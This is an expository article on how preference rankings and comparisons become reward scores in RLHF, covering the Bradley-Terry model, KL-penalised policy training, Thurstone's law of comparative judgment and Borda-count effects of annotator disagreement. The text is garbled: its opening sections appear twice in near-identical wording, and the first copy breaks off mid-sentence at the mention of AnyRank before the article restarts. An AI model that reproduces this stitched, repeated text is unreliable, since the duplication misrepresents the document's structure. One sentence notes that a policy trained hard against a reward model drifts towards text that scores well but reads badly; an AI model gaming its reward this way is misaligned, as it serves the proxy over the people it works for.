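# What Preference Rankings Reveal About Strength of Preference in Reward Learning

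## Order, strength and how a reward model is trained

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that turns human judgments into a numerical score for use in training. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers use those judgments to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number, the reward. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

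People comparing responses say only which one they prefer, but the rewards also represent how large the differences are. If three responses score 4, 3 and 1, the second gap is twice the first, and policy training uses that ratio even if nobody told the developers that one difference was twice as big as the other.

### From comparisons to scores

The approach dates from 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an objective from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two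 equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful.

To get numbers out of choices, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

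$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Other curves would also work, but they would give different gaps. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

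Training runs the formula backwards. For each comparison the reward model scores the response that the person chose, $y_c$, and the one they rejected, $y_r$, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big)$$

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and above 0.69 when the rejected response scores higher. It keeps shrinking as the lead grows but never reaches zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and developers have to set the zero point themselves. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a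 constant spread.

Most later work on language models used OpenAI's version as its template. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and asked them to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses yield 6 comparisons and 9 yield 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaged the loss over them.

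Splitting a ranking into pairs preserves the order but adds no information about how much better one response is than another. In a ranking A, B, C, D, the pair of A and D enters the loss in the same form as the pair of A and B, with one response chosen and one rejected. Training still gives the scores some spacing. In practice, something must limit the distance between the first and last scores. With three responses and that distance fixed at its limit, the loss on the first and last pair is constant, and the other two terms have the smallest sum when the middle score is exactly halfway. A labeller who thought the second response nearly as good as the first and one who thought it nearly as bad as the third would submit the same ranking, and that ranking alone would pull the middle score towards halfway in both cases.

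Annotators often record how much better one response is than the other, using labels such as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert writes that the most common practice is to discard the degree and keep only which response was preferred.

### How the reward trains the policy

The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the average score goes up. Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that trains hard enough against it drifts towards text that scores well and reads badly, with repeated phrases or sudden changes of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

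$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, subtracting the starting model's log probability for each response from the policy's, and averaging the results. $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used this penalty, and according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still did in 2026.

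This objective has an exact solution, which depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take three responses that start out equally likely, with $\beta = 10$. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 produce a policy that chooses them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, which is close to where they started. Rewards of 100, 2 and 1 put more than 99.9% on the first. A developer can offset an overall change of scale, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. But changing $\beta$ cannot make rewards of 3, 2 and 1 equivalent to 100, 2 and 1, because the ratio of the gaps is different.

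### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information covers which response is better, but not by how much. Cardinal information covers the relative sizes of the differences. The two sets of rewards above contain the same ordinal information but imply different preferences about a gamble.

Suppose one policy always gives the middle of three responses, and another tosses a coin and gives either the best or the worst. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, the coin-tossing policy averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the middle response, so the two policies are equally good. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the coin-tossing policy averages 50.5 and is much better. If they are 3, 2.9 and 1, the policy that gives the middle response is better, 2.9 to 2. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so someone who had only the ranking could not tell which policy was better. Asking people to compare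 the two policies' outputs would not help either, because the coin-tossing policy wins half of those comparisons in every case.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example in which order is not enough. An AI system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The paper also acknowledges that order is enough when nothing is uncertain and the system can simply take the best option. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test. A source of data is good enough for a task if every reward function that fits the data equally well leads to the same result on that task. A ranking passes this test for picking the top response but fails it for maximising mean reward under a KL penalty,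 as the 37% and 99.9% figures show.

Counting wins can even reverse the order of the averages. *AnyRank*, a paper on ranking robot-style control policies by repeated trials,

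## Order, strength and how a reward model is trained

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that turns human judgments into a numerical score for use in further training. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers use those judgments to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single number, the reward. They then train the language model to produce high-reward responses more often. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

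The people doing the comparing only rank the responses, but the rewards also specify how large the differences between responses are. If three responses score 4, 3 and 1, the second gap is twice the first, and policy training uses that ratio even if nobody ever told the developers that the second difference was twice as big.

### From comparisons to scores

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an objective from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal,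 or declared them impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful.

To get numbers out of choices, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

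$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Other curves would also work, but would give different gaps. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

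Training runs the formula backwards. For each comparison the reward model scores the response that the person chose, $y_c$, and the one they rejected, $y_r$, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big)$$

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss from maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2. It shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and developers have to set the zero point themselves. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

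OpenAI developed the method that became standard for language models. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and asked them to rank 4 to 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses yield 6 comparisons and 9 yield 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaged the loss over them.

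Splitting a ranking into pairs preserves the order but adds no information about distance. In a ranking A, B, C, D, the pair A and D enters the loss in the same form as A and B, with one response chosen and the other rejected. Training still produces some spacing between the scores, which is easy to work out for three responses. Suppose something, such as a short training run, limits the distance between the first and last scores. With that distance at its limit, the loss on the first and last responses is constant, and the other two losses have the smallest sum when the middle score is exactly halfway. A labeller who thought the second response nearly as good as the first and one who thought it nearly as bad as the third would give the same ranking, and that ranking alone would pull the middle score towards halfway in both cases.

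Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert writes that the most common practice is to discard this information and keep only which response they preferred.

### How the reward trains the policy

The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the average score goes up. Without some restraint this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that trains hard enough against it drifts towards text that scores well and reads badly, with repeated phrases or sudden changes of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

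$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its estimate is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-probability the policy gives each response minus the log-probability the starting model gives it. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used this penalty, and most RLHF implementations still did in 2026, by Lambert's account.

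This objective has an exact solution, which depends on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 10$. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 barely change the policy, giving the responses probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%. Rewards of 100, 2 and 1 put more than 99.9% on the first. A developer can offset a change in the overall scale of the rewards by adjusting $\beta$, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. But no adjustment of $\beta$ can make rewards of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same policy as rewards of 100, 2 and 1, because the ratio of the gaps is different.

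### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information covers only which response is better, while cardinal information concerns the relative sizes of the differences. The two sets of rewards above rank the responses identically but disagree about a gamble.

Suppose one policy always gives the middle of three responses, and another tosses a coin and gives either the best or the worst. If the responses have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the coin-tossing policy averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the middle response, so the two policies are equally good. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the coin-tossing policy averages 50.5 and is much better. If they are 3, 2.9 and 1, it averages 2 again, and always giving the middle response is better, at 2.9. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so it cannot show which policy is better. Asking people to compare the two policies' outputs would not help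 either, because the coin-tossing policy wins half of those comparisons in every case.

The usual justification for representing preferences with a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences obey four axioms, a single utility function represents them, and rational choice maximises its average. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing. A simpler problem is that the theorem uses choices between gambles to determine how far apart utilities are, whereas labellers rank responses.

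Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give a practical version of the coin toss in *ResponseRank*, where an AI system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. They also concede that when outcomes are certain, the best policy depends only on their order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general test, by which a source of data is good enough for a task if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result on that task. A ranking passes this test for picking the top response but fails it for maximising mean reward under a KL penalty, as the 37% and 99.9% figures show.

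Counting wins can rank a policy above one with a higher average score. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with three policies. The first scores 1 on 30% of trials and 0 otherwise, the second scores 1 on 70% of trials and 0 otherwise, and the third always scores 0.85. The third has the highest average. The second beats it by 0.15 on about 70% of trials and loses the rest by 0.85, so a Bradley-Terry fit, which counts only wins, puts the second on top. More data doesn't correct this order and only reduces the fit's uncertainty about it.

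### What noise adds

Real labellers are inconsistent, and their inconsistency is useful because it indicates how strong their preferences are. If people choose A over B 73 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 1. If they choose B over C 88 times in 100, that gap is about 2, twice the first. A single ranking of A, B and C would not contain this ratio. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons carry this cardinal information, while noiseless ones, which a perfectly reliable labeller would give, carry only the order.

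The size of the gap still depends on what the developer assumes about the noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, the 88 wins in 100 imply a gap of about 2.5 instead of 2.0.

A bigger difficulty is that in RLHF most pairs get only one label, so there are no frequencies to use. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a model fitted to single labels can in principle push its score gaps towards infinity, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. The main thing preventing this is the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar scores to similar responses and so pool evidence from similar comparisons. In their simulations, where the true utilities were known, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model recovered some of the real differences in strength. They call that information indirect and potentially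 weak, which seems fair.

### Three meanings of strength

"Strength of preference" can mean how consistently one person chooses, how many people agree, or how much the difference matters. These are easy to confuse, but they can vary separately. For example, everyone in an office might consistently choose one brand of coffee over another while caring little which they get.

Suppose an office kitchen stocks oat milk and cow's milk, and Ana and Ben both take oat milk every day for a month. Ana likes it slightly better and wouldn't mind using cow's milk if it ran out. Ben takes it because cow's milk could put him in hospital. Their records are identical and perfectly consistent, even though the choice matters hugely to Ben and hardly at all to Ana. Of the twenty people in the office, eleven take oat milk and nine take cow's milk, so agreement across the office is only slightly better than an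 even split.

A Bradley-Terry fit to these choices depends on whose choices it includes. One choice from each person gives a reward gap of log(11/9), or about 0.2, which is close to indifference. A month of choices from Ana alone, or from Ben alone, gives a gap with no upper limit.

Consistency is the meaning of preference strength closest to the model's assumptions. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which studies language models as judges, treats a judge's reversal of its verdict on a close pair as expected noise, since the model gives both outcomes nearly equal probability. A reversal on a lopsided pair is much stronger evidence that the judge is unreliable.

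RLHF data usually reflect agreement between labellers instead, because many people contribute and few see the same pair twice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labellers chose independently, that rate would correspond to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.6. But the same rate could come from labellers who all waver or from groups with firm, opposing preferences, and the office's 0.2 has the same ambiguity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ, identifying how their preferences vary requires rankings of three or more options, not just pairwise choices. Few datasets would let anyone check, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). MultiPref, which keeps individual labels, has four per comparison.

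Importance is the hardest of the three to infer from choices. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) write the probability of a choice as $\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)/q\big)$, where $q$ is the amount of noise on that prompt. Doubling both the reward difference and the noise leaves the probability unchanged, so a large difference on a confusing prompt can produce the same choice probabilities as a small difference on a clear one.

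Attempts to add information about strength of preference can end up deriving it from the same kind of ordinal data that lacks it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that two 2024 methods adjusted training for intensity of preference but took the intensity from a reward model trained on ordinal feedback. So for any method that turns comparisons or ranks into scores, from 1920s psychology to 2026 policy training, it matters what determines the spacing between the scores and which kind of strength, if any, that spacing measures.

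## Thurstone: strength inferred from how often judges disagree

In the 1920s, long before anyone trained a reward model, psychologists wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which no instrument could record. Their judges could report only which of two specimens looked better. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, used how often the judges disagreed to infer how far apart in quality two specimens were. If 90% of judges choose A over B but only 55% choose B over C, he reasoned, then A and B are further apart than B and C.

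Strength of preference here means how consistently one judge chooses when repeating a comparison many times, or how often judges agree when many of them make it once each. Thurstone used the same mathematics for both, which caused much later trouble.

### The law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone assumed that a judge's impression of a specimen's quality varies from one look to the next, following a normal distribution centred on the specimen's position on the scale. He called the standard deviation of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. A judge comparing two specimens gets one impression of each and picks the specimen with the higher one. The worse specimen therefore wins sometimes, and it wins more often when the two are closer together on the scale.

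In its general form the law reads

$$S_A-S_B=z_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S$ is a position on the scale, $\sigma$ is a dispersion, and $z_{AB}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of judgments favouring A. The correlation $\rho$ accounts for the two impressions moving together, as when a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens. Even if every pair has the same correlation, five specimens leave nine unknowns to estimate from ten proportions.

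Thurstone described five cases of the law, and the simplest, Case V, assumes that the impressions are independent and all the dispersions equal. The derivation is short. The difference between two independent normal impressions is itself normal, with mean $S_A-S_B$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. A wins whenever that difference is positive, so

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A-S_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

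where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. Choices alone cannot reveal $\sigma$, so it serves as the unit. Thurstone set $\sigma$ to 1, which makes every gap 1.41 times $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Setting $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ to 1 removes the constant:

$$S_A-S_B=\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. Under Case V, the gaps are 0.50 and 0.99, so the second is about twice the first. The gaps also add up, so A should lie 1.49 above C and beat it about 93% of the time. If judges preferred A to C only 80% of the time, no three positions on a line would reproduce all three proportions. Preferences can also form a cycle, which no line can represent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute dominates each comparison.

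Thurstone ran such a check in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He gave 266 students all 171 pairs of 19 offences and asked which offence in each pair was more serious. The resulting scale, with a separate dispersion for each offence, implied that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Other pairs were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. The same answers were used to build the scale, so this check tests only its internal consistency.

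For a single judge, Thurstone considered the normal curve a definition, because he spaced the scale so that the judge's impressions of a specimen would be normally distributed. This definition can still be tested, since a spacing that makes the impressions of one specimen normal should do the same for neighbouring specimens. He reported that a rectangular distribution failed badly. He also conceded that he had no proof that the normal curve was the best choice, only close agreement with the data.

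### Counting wins in full rankings

Comparing every pair of 20 specimens takes 190 judgments per judge. Ranking them is much less work, and Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) showed how to get the proportions from rankings. He split each ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT team later did. He then counted the share of judges who placed A above B and applied Case V to that share. Each ranking counts as one vote on A against B, however many places separate them.

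Counting all those votes by hand was slow in 1931, so Thurstone devised a shortcut that needs only a table of how many judges put each item in each place. For every place, it multiplies the share of judges who put A there by the share who put B higher. The sum of these products, plus half the chance of both landing in the same place, estimates how often B beats A. He tested it on 20 handwriting specimens that 370 people had ranked for another researcher, who had counted the votes for every pair. The estimates differed from the counted proportions by 0.8 of a percentage point on average.

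Psychologists still scale rankings this way. R Documentation's *thurstone {psych}* describes a function for the statistics language R that accepts either choice proportions or full rankings. William Revelle, who wrote the function, warns that it reports a practically perfect fit even for 100 random orderings. Random orderings make every proportion roughly 50%, so the model puts all the items at about the same point and predicts 50% for every pair. The fit looks good because the statistic compares the small leftover errors with the much larger proportions. A good fit of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures anything.

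This method can't infer distances from one judge's single ranking, because every pair in it has a proportion of 100% or 0%, and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. Thurstone wrote that the distances between successive ranks are ordinarily unknown, but that one can occasionally assume the items' values follow a normal distribution and derive the spacing from that assumption.

### Normal or logistic noise

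The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure as Case V but a different noise distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's model. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) presents the two formulas as the logistic and probit cases of one statistical family, where "probit" refers to the normal link function.

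Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, divide a response's utility into a part that everyone shares and a part that varies between people. The shared part determines which response most people prefer, and the distribution of the varying part determines how large the majority is. Inferring the utility gap between two responses from the size of the majority therefore requires an assumption about that distribution.

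The choice of model hardly matters for ordinary proportions. In the example above, Bradley-Terry gives gaps of 0.80 and 1.66, which add up to 2.46 and a 92% chance that A beats C. Thurstone's model gave 93%. Even if the other two proportions were known exactly, it would take more than 2,000 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors. The models diverge when one side nearly always wins. The table expresses each gap as a multiple of the gap for a 69% majority, so that the models can be compared despite their different units.

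| Share choosing the better item | Gap under the normal link | Gap under the logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 69% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 84% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Policy training magnifies the discrepancy because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. With rewards in the table's units and $\beta=1$, the same 99.9% majority raises the odds of the better response about 500-fold under the normal link and about 5,600-fold under the logistic. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic curve came to be preferred because it fit the data better and was mathematically convenient. Neither reason gives a developer much information about the far right of the curve, where the data are thinnest.

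Estimates of large gaps are also unstable. If A wins 999 of 1,000 comparisons, the normal gap is 3.09, and one changed vote brings it down to 2.88. Near an even split, one changed vote would move the gap by less than 0.003. Thurstone knew this and gave extreme proportions less weight in his calculations.

### When every judgment goes the same way

When every judge prefers the same item, the gap has no upper limit under either link. In the handwriting data, every judge placed specimen 1 in the top 12 and specimen 20 in the bottom 7, so none preferred specimen 20 to specimen 1. Taken alone, that pair implies an infinite distance. The specimens in between make a finite estimate possible, because each one's placements overlap with its neighbours' and the smaller gaps can be added up. For Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting scores are finite as long as no group of items has won all its comparisons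 with the rest.

A prompt with two responses and one label always fails that condition. One remedy is a penalty on large scores, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) add in *Distributional Preference Learning* because the plain loss sometimes has no minimum. The penalty then determines the gap between the scores. For a single pair in which the same response always wins, their formula gives a gap of 2.1 with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and 3.9 with a coefficient of 0.01. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), which applies Case V to tests of perceived quality, also found that a prior assumption of finite distances was important in its experiments.

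Sparse data make this a routine problem in reward modelling. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot league tables, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One table ranked 130 models using 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward model's training set typically contains N responses and N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared only once. Estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

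A neural reward model avoids this problem by pooling evidence from similar comparisons, since it computes every score from an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response. Suppose 1,000 pairs, each from a different prompt and labelled once, differ mainly in that one response is direct and the other rambles, and annotators pick the direct one 840 times. A model that detects only directness fits these choices best with a score gap of 1.66, the Bradley-Terry gap for 84%. The gap now measures how consistently directness wins across prompts and annotators. This model would give two prompts the same gap even if directness was vital on one and trivial on the other.

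Sun and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry assumptions, such a network recovers the true reward differences if it has enough comparisons and the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding. Their error bound divides by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. This product is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%, so the same small error in a predicted probability can cause an error in the reward difference about 250 times larger at 99.9% than for the even split. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

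### Equally often noticed differences

Before Thurstone, makers of quality scales assumed that differences noticed equally often are equal. On this assumption, if 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, B would lie midway between A and C. Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that this holds only when the judges' impressions are equally spread out for all three items.

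His counterexample uses three handwriting specimens that are progressively harder to judge. Suppose A, B and C have dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with B one unit above A and C 1.5 units above B. By the general law with no correlation, the first comparison gives $1/\sqrt{1+2.25}=0.55$ and the second gives $1.5/\sqrt{2.25+5.06}=0.55$. In both comparisons, 71% of judgments would favor the higher specimen, so the gaps would be equal under Case V even though the second is 50% larger.

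Equal gaps can also produce unequal proportions. Thurstone imagined B and C at the same point on the scale, with judges agreeing closely about B and differing widely about C. Against a weaker specimen A, B might win 90 or 95% of the time, and C only 70 or 80%. At 92% and 75%, Case V would place B about twice as far above A as it places C. Disagreement about an item pulls all its results towards 50%, so the item looks worse than it is against weak opponents and better than it is against strong ones.

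Thurstone thought equal dispersions were plausible for lifted weights, which look alike and differ only in heaviness, but doubtful for something like English compositions. Language model responses are much more like compositions. Bradley-Terry also assumes equally spread noise, so a controversial answer and a bland one get the same spread. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, he later developed a way to estimate the dispersions and a criterion for deciding when Case V is adequate.

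### When annotators want different things

Moving from one judge to a group also requires assuming that people's opinions of an item are normally distributed. In his 1927 statement of the law, Thurstone considered this safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices. In the study of offences, he called pooling 266 students a weak point in his argument.

RLHF annotators can easily disagree, often because of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't shown to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context orders the responses by a voting rule called Borda count. In their version, a response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses.

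For example, suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two. B loses to A but beats C by five votes to zero, so its average share of the vote is 70%, against 60% for A and 20% for C. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these votes gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of the annotators prefer A. (The scores stay finite despite the unanimous vote for B over C, because C wins some votes against A and A wins some against B.) Without C in the data, A scores higher than B.

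The size of the gap between A and B, and even which of them scores higher, therefore depends on which other responses the annotators saw. Annotators could exploit this. If the three who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, A would finish first with 60%, ahead of C with 50% and B with 40%. Thurstone's data on offences contain a similar reversal. When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% judged homicide more serious, but the scale, which averages over comparisons with every offence, ranked rape as more serious. He suggested that unreliable data might explain this, which is possible with 266 students.

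The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result for an idealised setting and notes that sparse samples and a shared reward function make the rule harder to see in practice. Developers can also change the rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make it respect majority preferences between pairs.

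The Borda count discards how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to replacing each annotator's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging the percentiles. They illustrate the effect with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 20 units, the average effect is a gain of 3.2. But 80% of users vote against including it, so its Bradley-Terry score is 1.39 below the alternative's. The score would be the same if the poorer students gained 200 units, because they would still vote the same way.

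Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns a single utility function from comparisons alone will, for some populations, rank options in the wrong order of average utility, however much data it has. They also point out that ignoring extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

Their positive result is closer to Thurstone's Case V. If the variation around the average utility is independent and has the same distribution for every response, Bradley-Terry training recovers the order of the average utilities, under mild conditions that normal noise satisfies. So if people's judgments have normal noise, a developer who fits a logistic curve to them will misestimate the large gaps in utility but, with enough data, will get the order right.

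Siththaranjan and colleagues also built reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. One version estimates a mean and a standard deviation, and its loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

which is Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions and no correlation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a similar idea and derives Bradley-Terry as a special case.

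The team tested their models on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with nothing to indicate which was which. In the mean-and-variance model, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when it was trained on helpfulness labels alone, and 77% on harmlessness labels alone. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, so the model had detected the conflict between the two sets of labels. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution cut this to 20%, or 13% for a version that didn't assume a normal curve, and lowered the accuracy of helpfulness judgments by about two points. Both new models did worse than the ordinary one without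 this cautious scoring rule, at 31% and 32%, so the benefit came from using the estimated disagreement to avoid risky responses.

### When the right order is enough

Given how uncertain the gaps are, one response is to stop relying on them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only what they call order consistency. For any two responses, the learned scores should differ in the same direction as the true ones:

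$$\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)>0$$

Any learned reward that meets this condition is an increasing function of the true reward, possibly a very distorted one. The Bradley-Terry model is meant to recover both the right order and accurate choice probabilities, which they describe as a potentially harder problem.

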